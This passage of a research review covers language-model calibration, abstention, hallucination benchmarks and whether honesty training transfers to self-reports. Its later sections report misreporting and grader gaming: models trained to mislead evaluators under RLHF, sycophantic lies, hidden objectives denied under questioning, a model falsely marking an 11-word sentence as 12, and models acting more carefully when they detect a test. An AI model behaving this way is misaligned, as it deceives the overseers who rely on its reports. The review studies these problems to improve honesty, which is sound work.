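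In their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations orders pairs of right and wrong answers better, on average, than every score based on its token probabilities:

$$\bar{K}_{\text{internal}} > \max_{S} \bar{K}_{S} + \Delta$$

Here $\bar{K}$ is the average share of correctly ordered pairs, $S$ ranges over the outward scores, and $\Delta$ is a margin that excludes differences due to chance. The outward scores were answer probability, length-adjusted answer probability, and P(True). The internal score was a linear probe trained on other questions.

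The test used about 1,700 questions about who someone married, which company made a product, which record label an artist belonged to and who wrote a book. For each question, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. In all three models, the probe ordered more pairs correctly than the best outward score, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison left out stated confidence, so the gap between the activations and the models' own words may be even larger.

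For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers added the right answer to the list for these questions. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. This is less surprising if the list had few wrong answers, because a random ranking would put the right answer above ten wrong ones about 9% of the time. The result for pairs of answers doesn't depend on the number of wrong answers in this way.

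The apparent conflict with the DeepMind studies arises largely because the probes had different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues compare different answers to the same question. A model deciding whether to abstain has one answer and must judge whether that answer is wrong, which requires a score that is comparable across questions. A probe could score Volvo above BMW on every question about buses and still not help predict which of those questions the model will get wrong. The question sets also differ. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and its multiple-choice version shows the model the right answer among the options, so there is less scope for knowledge that the model holds but cannot retrieve.

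Hidden knowledge complicates training models to abstain. Wei and colleagues, for example, used imitation training to teach a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed in 256 attempts. But according to Gekhman and colleagues, a model can fail a question 1,000 times while its activations rank the right answer first. "I don't know" is still the better reply for the user, because the alternative is a wrong answer. But it reflects only what the model can produce, so even a model that abstained exactly when it would otherwise be wrong would not fully report the knowledge in its activations.

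Better selection can recover only a little of this knowledge. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, the models got 12% more questions right, in relative terms, than with their single most probable answer. They could have gained a further 40% if the samples had included the right answers.

### What calibration training would have to change

Kumaran suggests that current training may cause the decision-truth gap. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could reward models for sounding suitably cautious and declining at suitable moments, even if the signal behind this behaviour does not predict correctness. His experiments do not test this idea, because he measured each model as its developer released it and did not compare the same model before and after training with a calibration reward such as RLCR. The average gap of +0.16 therefore does not show that such training fails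 to connect stated confidence to correctness.

A before-and-after comparison would have to report both AUROCs as well as the gap between them. Suppose stated confidence starts with an AUROC of 0.56 for correctness and 0.72 for abstention, a gap of +0.16. If training raises the correctness AUROC to 0.70 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap falls to +0.02 and users have a much better guide to errors. If training instead lowers the abstention AUROC to 0.58, the gap also falls to +0.02, but stated confidence is no better at identifying errors and much worse at predicting whether the model abstains.

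Even a higher AUROC for correctness would fit both the tracking explanation and the grader explanation. To distinguish them, a researcher could repeat the steering experiment on the trained model, using a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones within a single topic. If training has connected the model's stated confidence to its evidence, adding this pattern should change the stated confidence more than it did before training.

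Kumaran proposes going further by directly training the model's internal state after it answers, so that this state tracks correctness more closely while still helping the model withhold unreliable answers. This could improve both the model's stated confidence and its decisions about when to withhold an answer, since both seem to draw on that state. But the model could also learn to game the measurement of its activations, a risk that Prasad and colleagues avoided by using a frozen copy of the model.

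## Deployed models: commercial incentives and measured error rates

Companies that sell language models decide how readily their products decline questions, and customers and leaderboards give them conflicting incentives. Public tests now measure the results for dozens of commercial models. Some recent models make far fewer factual errors than their predecessors, but readers can learn little from the scores about how the developers achieved this.

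### What buyers gain from fewer false statements

A model's false statements can cost customers money when they rely on them. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases. Voss also reports that the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of the price of an Australian government report with invented references, and that a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The article is a news summary, and at least one of its figures about AI models appears to be wrong. If its account of these cases is accurate, false statements have cost both customers and a developer money, but the cases don't show how much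 more anyone would pay for a model that makes fewer of them.

Checking a model's claims also takes a long time. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Each claim took about five minutes because they had to understand the academic papers first. If a model reliably marked its doubtful claims, a buyer could check only those.

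Some tests for professional users now penalize false statements heavily. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, worked with Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, on a benchmark of legal tasks. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a memo or other document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Abandoning the task earns a model nothing, but the rule gives it a strong incentive to leave out any claim it is unsure of.

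Developers advertise reliability too. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* notes that Google promoted Carbon partly on its honesty, with a test for "unsupported claims". In OpenAI's blog post about their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call humility one of the company's core values and cite its published rules for model behaviour, under which it is better to express uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong, but these are statements of intent. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests that the lowest hallucination score could be a significant selling point, though this is a journalist's opinion, not a finding about what buyers choose.

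Most of these penalties depend on somebody finding the error. An opposing lawyer can look up a case name in minutes but may not notice a subtle mistake in the summary of a real case. Commercial pressure therefore gives developers a direct reason to remove errors that are easy to check. It reduces other errors only if the same training happens to reduce them too.

### What pushes developers towards answering

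In the same post, OpenAI describes pressure in the other direction, claiming that most published comparisons rank models by accuracy alone, "motivating developers to build models that guess rather than hold back". The benchmark survey in the theory section supports the claim about scoring. The claim about motives is OpenAI's view of its own industry. It carries some weight because it is an admission of sorts, but OpenAI was also arguing for a change in how others grade its models.

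In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had recorded on its factual test, but hallucinated more than the leading models. One release isn't enough to show that OpenAI chose accuracy over caution, but publishing the case against guessing evidently did not determine how its next models would behave.

Another common argument is that users prefer confident answers. The critic quoted by Science Norway predicted that people would abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer. Testing this would require giving users the same model at different levels of caution and recording which version they kept using. Preferences would probably differ between someone settling a pub argument and someone drafting a contract.

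Extra reasoning and searching also cost the developer money, and they don't reliably reduce errors. In HalluHard's legal questions, 46.4% of GPT-5.2's claims failed the check when it answered without reasoning, compared with 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, although it made more claims and cited more sources as its effort increased.

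### OpenAI's comparison of two small models

OpenAI's post illustrates the trade-off with results on SimpleQA, the set of short, hard factual questions also used in the DeepMind studies. The last two columns are calculated from the post's figures. Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions | Net score |
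|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |

Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come first by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. When the newer model answered, it was right nearly twice as often as o4-mini. Even so, the newer model would have had a slightly better net score if it had declined every question.

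The table compares two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of abstention training. The models may differ in size, training data and reasoning as well as in how their developer rewarded abstention. Treating them as one model before and after abstention training would give a $J$ of 0.57, with 49 of 75 errors withheld and only 2 of 24 right answers lost. But the table does not show how many of the 52 declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered correctly. It might be able to answer more questions than o4-mini but decline some of them, or be able to answer fewer but choose very well which ones to attempt.

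The figures make purely random abstention unlikely. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had declined questions at random, its 46% accuracy on the rest would mean that it could correctly answer about 46% of the whole set, almost twice as many as o4-mini. That would be a possible but large jump between two small models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy on a similar test of recalled facts correlates strongly with model size. To isolate the effect of training, OpenAI would have to compare checkpoints of a single model that differ only in the reward for abstaining, and make each one guess on the questions it declined.

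### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of recalled facts, is the main public source of error rates on such facts for current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

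A grading model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The main score is

$$\text{Net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in TruthRL's three-way reward, so the break-even confidence is again 50%, though the prompt does not state this threshold. A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test launched in November 2025.

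Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it didn't get right, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The table applies this rate to the 80/40 model from the first section.

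| Policy | Right / wrong / declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 / 40 / 0 | +20 | 100% | 40% |
| Decline half at random | 30 / 20 / 50 | +10 | 29% | 40% |
| Decline the harder half | 40 / 10 / 50 | +30 | 17% | 20% |
| Decline everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0% | – |

Random abstention cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 29%, even though the model's answers are no more reliable. The net score is more informative because it falls with random abstention and rises when the model declines questions it would have answered wrongly.

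Real models show the same effect. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, one of the better hallucination rates, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, more than it got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026 lists the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small stores few obscure facts, so it must have reached that rate mostly by not answering questions it couldn't answer correctly.

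### From November 2025 to late 2026

The best net score on the original questions rose from 13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of questions. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it was wrong on about 41%.

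Fable 5.1's error rate is 17 points lower than Gemini's, mostly because it answers more questions correctly. With Gemini's 88% hallucination rate, it would still have answered only 29% of questions wrongly, so higher accuracy accounts for about 12 of the 17 points. The other 5 come from giving a wrong answer less often when it lacks the correct one. Fewer errors on a leaderboard are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of better abstention.

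The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A March 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis gives their accuracy as 56% and 55% respectively. Since Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 39 to about 23 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by one.

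This is a better comparison than OpenAI's because the models are successive versions from one developer and score about the same on this measure of knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro also attempted nearly every question, so its answers reasonably approximate forced guesses, which puts $J$ at about 0.40. The newer model could still have learned more facts but abstained on questions about them. The March listing also calls for some caution because it gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, while that model's launch figures imply about 49%.

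In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version 1.1 that leaves out questions most models had come to answer correctly. It now has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than before, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gave these leaders at the start of November:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
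|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Voss's headline figure of 4.2% for Carbon does not match this page. It is close to the rate for Argon, the Google model released shortly before Carbon, so the article may name the wrong model.

Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but was wrong on about 22%. Which model is better for a customer depends on how much harm a mistake does relative to the value of a right answer. If the harm is less than about half that value, Fable 5.1 is better. With a penalty of 9 per mistake, which corresponds to a 90% confidence target, Carbon would score about +18 per 100 questions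 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

Carbon almost certainly abstains selectively. Counting only correct and incorrect answers, it was right about 93% of the time. If it had declined questions at random, it would have to know the answers to about 93% of the whole set, but no model on the page gets more than 68% right. Something in Carbon, or in the system around it, separates questions it can answer from questions it can't, and the system uses this to decide when to decline.

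### How much the leading index rewards caution

Artificial Analysis combines AA-Omniscience with eight other tests in its Intelligence Index, a single score that companies quote when they launch a model. The Index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components. In version 4, each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucination, and the current version uses 10% and 5%.

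With these weights, reducing the hallucination rate by 20 percentage points adds one point to the Index. Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, 59 to 58, when it was announced. So a developer competing for first place has a reason to train for abstention, though raising accuracy by 10 percentage points would add the same point.

The weights also imply a confidence threshold. Suppose accuracy counts $w$ times as much as the hallucination rate. For a model with accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$, answering one more question raises its Index score on average only if the chance of being right is above

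$$p^* = \frac{1}{w(1-A) + (1-H)}$$

For a model with 60% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, the confidence threshold for answering was 91% under equal weights and is 67% now that accuracy counts double. For a model with the same hallucination rate but only 20% accuracy, the threshold is now 43%. The thresholds vary so much because each right answer removes a question from the hallucination rate's denominator, which makes the remaining errors count for more.

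Giving accuracy double weight therefore made the Index more favourable to answering, but it still discourages low-confidence guesses by knowledgeable models. That is a change from the leaderboards Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025, but this scoring applies to only 15% of the Index. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that makes up another 10%, still counts only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing on it.

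### HalluHard and the effect of search

Abstaining is easier when questions are short and have a single answer. The HalluHard benchmark is closer to professional use, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts the results with a claim by Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate.

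For conversations outside programming, an automated judge extracts individual claims, looks up the cited sources, and reads their full text where it can. A claim fails if the cited work does not exist as described or does not support what the model wrote. For programming, the judge checks each whole reply for invented packages, functions or installation commands. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of replies in programming, that failed.

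| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate, but the benefit was uneven. It did not help Opus with programming or GPT-5.2 with legal cases.

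On research questions, Fan, Delsad and colleagues report faulty references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search therefore cut the rate of faulty references by about four-fifths in both models, but cut the rate of unsupported content by only 65% for Opus 4.5 and 30% for GPT-5.2. In percentage points, unsupported content fell at least as much as faulty references, because its initial rate was much higher.

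The remaining errors are harder for customers to catch, because discovering that a paper doesn't contain the claimed result requires reading it, not just confirming that it exists. Fan, Delsad and colleagues attribute part of the problem to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved.

These rates don't measure the share of false statements in ordinary use. A true claim counts as an error if the cited source doesn't support it, and without search a model has to cite from memory. The judge agreed with the human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two humans on content. The tested models date from around the end of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

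HalluHard's figures also can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's, because they use different denominators. Opus 4.5 has a "hallucination rate" of 60% on HalluHard without search and, according to VentureBeat, 58% on AA-Omniscience with reasoning, but the similarity is a coincidence. The HalluHard rate is a proportion of the claims the model made, while the AA-Omniscience rate is a proportion of the questions it failed to get right and corresponds to a wrong answer on about 33% of all questions.

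Search gives a model information that it lacked, so the improvement in HalluHard is not evidence about abstention training. A smaller experiment in the same paper tested abstention with 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as pieces in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both kinds of question followed the same templates. Models declined more often when the item was invented, and made up answers more often when it was real but obscure.

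Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough about obscure items to prompt a guess but not enough to get it right, and nothing about invented ones. Zhang and colleagues' models almost always declined to describe made-up animals, but a model can pass this kind of abstention test by recognizing that a name is unfamiliar. It can still guess instead of abstaining when asked about obscure real things, which probably come up more often in real use.

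The experiment only partly supports the earlier finding that fine-tuning for reasoning reduces abstention. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models declined less often with reasoning. All the models declined much more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. A low error rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves when a user asks for a two-page answer with references.

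### What public scores cannot show

A public score can show that a model declines selectively, as Carbon's does, but not why. A lower hallucination rate could come from a reward for abstaining, from imitation of "I don't know" replies, from a separate checker that filters the answers, or from more reasoning before each answer. Some Claude entries on AA-Omniscience are labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model takes over some requests, so their scores may describe a system of two models.

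Developers' documents could fill this gap. OpenAI's SimpleQA table, from the GPT-5 system card (the developer's description of a model's tests and risks), gives only outcomes. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google's model card for Argon lists the usual data sources and typical training methods, and includes hallucinations among the general limitations of frontier models. By his account, hallucinations have decreased, and Google's safety report sometimes switches between older models so that Argon wins each comparison. Neither his summary of the model card nor his account of the safety report explains how a Google model reached a hallucination rate of 4% less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro's 88%.

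Scores also depend on the test situation. AA-Omniscience's prompt tells every model that declining is better than being wrong, which few users do. In several of the experiments described earlier, abstention changed sharply with the wording of the prompt. Mowshowitz adds that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognize that it is being tested, and that it is unclear how much this affects its results. He is discussing safety tests, so the effect on factual questions is unknown, but a model that is more careful when it detects a test would perform better on a leaderboard than in ordinary use.

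Memorization of the published questions does not seem to be a problem. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points. That doesn't rule out training on similar questions, because both sets come from the same process. A developer could reward caution on short, obscure, professional-sounding questions, which would improve both scores.

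AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered and whether the answer was right, but not how confident the model was, so nobody can calculate ECE or AUROC from the published results. Outside researchers generally can't read the activations of these commercial models either, which rules out the probing and steering experiments that DeepMind ran on Gemma. Carbon abstains selectively, as the tracking explanation predicts, but a model that had learned which kinds of obscure fact it tends to get wrong could produce the same score.

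## Tests of transfer: from questions with answer keys to questions without

A developer can reward accurate confidence only when a grader can check the answer. But users also ask questions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a contract clause will hold up in court. Developers also ask models about their own behavior, such as whether they followed instructions. The benefits of calibration training should carry over to such questions if the tracking explanation is right, and shrink if the grader explanation is right.

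RLCR lowered calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but those tasks also had answer keys, which researchers need to score a test. To study transfer, researchers keep an answer key out of training and use it only to score the results, or they plant something in the model, such as a hidden goal, and check whether the model reports it.

### Two policies that earn the same reward

A model can earn a high reward by reporting its own best estimate of the truth or by predicting what the grader will accept. Suppose a quiz's answer key repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model is 95% sure that the claim is false, but 90% sure that the key marks it true, because quiz books often repeat the myth. The table shows what each policy earns under the RLCR reward, $y - (q-y)^2$.

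| Question | Answer key | Own estimate | Reward | Grader prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra, 98% | 1.00 | Canberra, 98% | 1.00 |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes | No, 95% | −0.90 | Yes, 90% | 0.99 |
| Will this clause hold up in court? | None | What the model thinks likely | None | What a reviewer would find convincing | None |

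The policies earn the same reward on the first question, and grader prediction earns more on the second. The third question has no reward, so the model's reply depends on which policy it learned from the other questions.

The tracking explanation describes the own-estimate policy. Grader prediction is harder to detect than a memorized list of risky topics because it can also use the internal signal. On most quiz questions, the truth is the best guide to the answer key, so a grader-predicting model's confidence would also track its internal signal, and steering that signal would change the model's output. Only questions on which the grader's answer differs from the truth can distinguish the two policies.

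Fitting stated confidence to a faulty answer key can make it much less useful. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), two models answered trivia questions and stated a probability of being right. The researchers then chose a rule for adjusting these probabilities, using a key that accepts only exact matches and so tends to mark right answers as wrong when they are worded differently. On 141 test answers marked by people, the adjusted probabilities were worse than the original ones. At a threshold of 80%, using them meant accepting 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 and rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. The loss was smaller in a second test. The experiment concerns factual uncertainty. Because the researchers adjusted the probabilities outside the models, it shows which adjustment scores well under a faulty key, but not whether a model would learn to make it.

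There is better evidence that models learn to satisfy fallible graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect training reward with one based on the correct answers. Human approval rose much more under the imperfect reward, and so did people's rate of approving wrong answers. The models trained on correct answers became more accurate, but on the question-answering task their explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. The study measured answers and explanations, not stated confidence.

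### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, describes the same problem. Its example is an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people prefer plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans may let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. The predictor must have represented the tampering to predict the video, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

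The developers could add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple scenes in which people can be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would have the same training loss. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the scene, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match in every training scene and differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake, as the grader-predicting model does with the Great Wall.

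Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback which depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They also show that, under some conditions, correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem doesn't establish which policy training usually produces, and it doesn't cover methods that use the model's activations.

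*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy that tries to use the model's predictions of what a grader will accept. Developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, so that they can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The model would still have to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training to a better one.

### Why training on trivia might carry over

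Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that the reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and reading this off may be simpler than modelling how people interpret videos. The argument applies well to confidence, because a model could learn once to report its internal signal and then do so in every subject, whereas predicting graders means learning where each of them goes wrong. Predicting graders may also earn little extra reward, about 0.02 points per question if one question in 100 is like the Great Wall.

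If a model's replies about other things, such as whether it finished a task, also depended on the same signal, training on trivia could make those replies more honest too, without anyone needing an answer key for them.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives this hope some support. The researchers fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent and to help predict one another. On TruthfulQA and the GSM8K mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The models could evidently apply a concept close to truth consistently without being given the answers.

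But Christiano and colleagues point out that translation could become very complicated if a model represents the world quite differently from people. A predictor that tracked individual atoms would need a long translation to report how many people are in a room, while simulating human judgement would be no harder than before. Language models also have a head start on predicting graders, since pretraining teaches them to predict what people write.

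### Why it might not

Calibration training can use a signal about whether a statement about the world is right, but questions about a model's aims or conduct concern the model itself. Whether it ignored an instruction is a fact about its own behaviour, and it may be unable to put into words why it did so. Even for factual answers, the decision-truth gap suggests that what a model reports as confidence is partly something else, so there is no obvious reason for calibration training to improve its reports about its aims or conduct.

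A model may also have a reason to conceal what it knows. Under TruthRL's three-way reward, a model that is 90% sure of a trivia answer loses 0.8 points on average by pretending not to know, so training with an answer key discourages the pretense. If someone asks the same model whether it tampered with a test, an admission may lower its reward and a denial may be exposed as a lie. "I don't know" is then the safest reply, and a grader can't mark it wrong without knowing what the model knows. Abstention training might make this reply more believable, because users would have learned to expect it to be sincere.

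### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well a truth signal transfers to a harder task without labels. The study concerns factual judgement, and its scores come from base models' token probabilities and activations rather than a chatbot's stated confidence. One method trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to other tasks. Other methods used no labels.

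On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons transferred well to sequences of computer commands, distinguishing safe from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. On the 8B model, the AUROC was only 0.67.

The researchers gave the 8B model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of public statements by politicians and others, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. A method that looks for the most prominent distinction in the data finds truth only if no other distinction is more prominent.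 Whether somebody agrees with an answer is the kind of thing a model that predicts a grader's judgments would attend to.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political opinion, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the mathematics extreme scores and the opinions scores near the middle. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means that the method gave equally confident scores to both. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task reached 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. None of the methods trained a model to state its confidence, so RLCR, which does, might do better.

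Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked more directly whether models have one truth signal or several. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others.

The researchers then tested the probes on the model's own sycophantic lies. The model first answered a science or mathematics question. The researchers later repeated the question, adding a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and collected the cases where the model switched. The probes trained on the five kinds of statement were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. This test falls between factual uncertainty and wider self-report, because it concerns facts that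 the model misstates to please someone.

A probe trained on all the domains together detected sycophantic lies, so a shared signal exists. But its training data included labelled examples of sycophantic lying, which a developer lacks when there is no answer key. Steering the model along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along the narrower directions improved them, so the model may not use the shared signal when it answers.

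Post-training seems to widen the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues did not isolate which part of post-training was responsible, but the result seems to count against the idea that training on approved answers would bring a model's various reports closer together.

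### Training models to admit false answers

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes the most direct experiment on transfer from trivia to self-report. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two copies of each, one in which the model gave the right answer and one in which it gave a false answer. In both copies, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

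The test used four long tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret objective and told the model not to reveal it. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference but use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost much more. When asked whether it had a hidden objective, the untrained model always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. With follow-up questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

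Li and colleagues then separated the model's belief from the answer key, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. One version of the training data followed the key and taught the model to call its usual answer false. The other followed the model's apparent belief and taught it to call that answer true. Training on the key almost eliminated the transfer to hidden objectives, while training on the apparent belief restored much, but not all, of it.

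This result matters for every method that rewards confidence against an answer key. When the model is confidently wrong, the reward teaches it to contradict its belief, and in this experiment that did little for honesty elsewhere. However, Li and colleagues used only questions on which the model's belief and the key conflicted. In ordinary training such questions are a minority, and nobody knows how large that minority must be before the transfer disappears.

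The transfer also depended on the model producing the false answers itself. When the false answer was already in the conversation and the model was trained only on the admission, it revealed no details of its objectives. RLCR meets this condition because it trains models on answers they write themselves, but it does not train them to admit to deliberate falsehoods.

The F1 score should be read with caution because the secret objective was in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The model also admitted objectives whether or not it had carried them out. The training made it less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some of the confessions may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to keep secrets when told to, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They did not test objectives that a model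 had acquired in training.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI trains broader self-reporting directly instead of relying on transfer from trivia questions. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers a user, and OpenAI then uses a system message to request a confession. This is a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. The model is therefore not penalized for admitting that it cheated, which removes the incentive to say "I don't know" when that is convenient.

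One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, in effect telling the grader that it had complied, but wrote in its confession that it had not.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, for example when the model hadn't detected its mistake. If that is right, the model fails to confess for the same reason it makes confident factual errors, which is that it has no signal to report.

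The judge that scores confessions has no answer key. To explain why honesty emerges anyway, OpenAI assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the judge. This is much the same simplicity argument as the one for direct translation.

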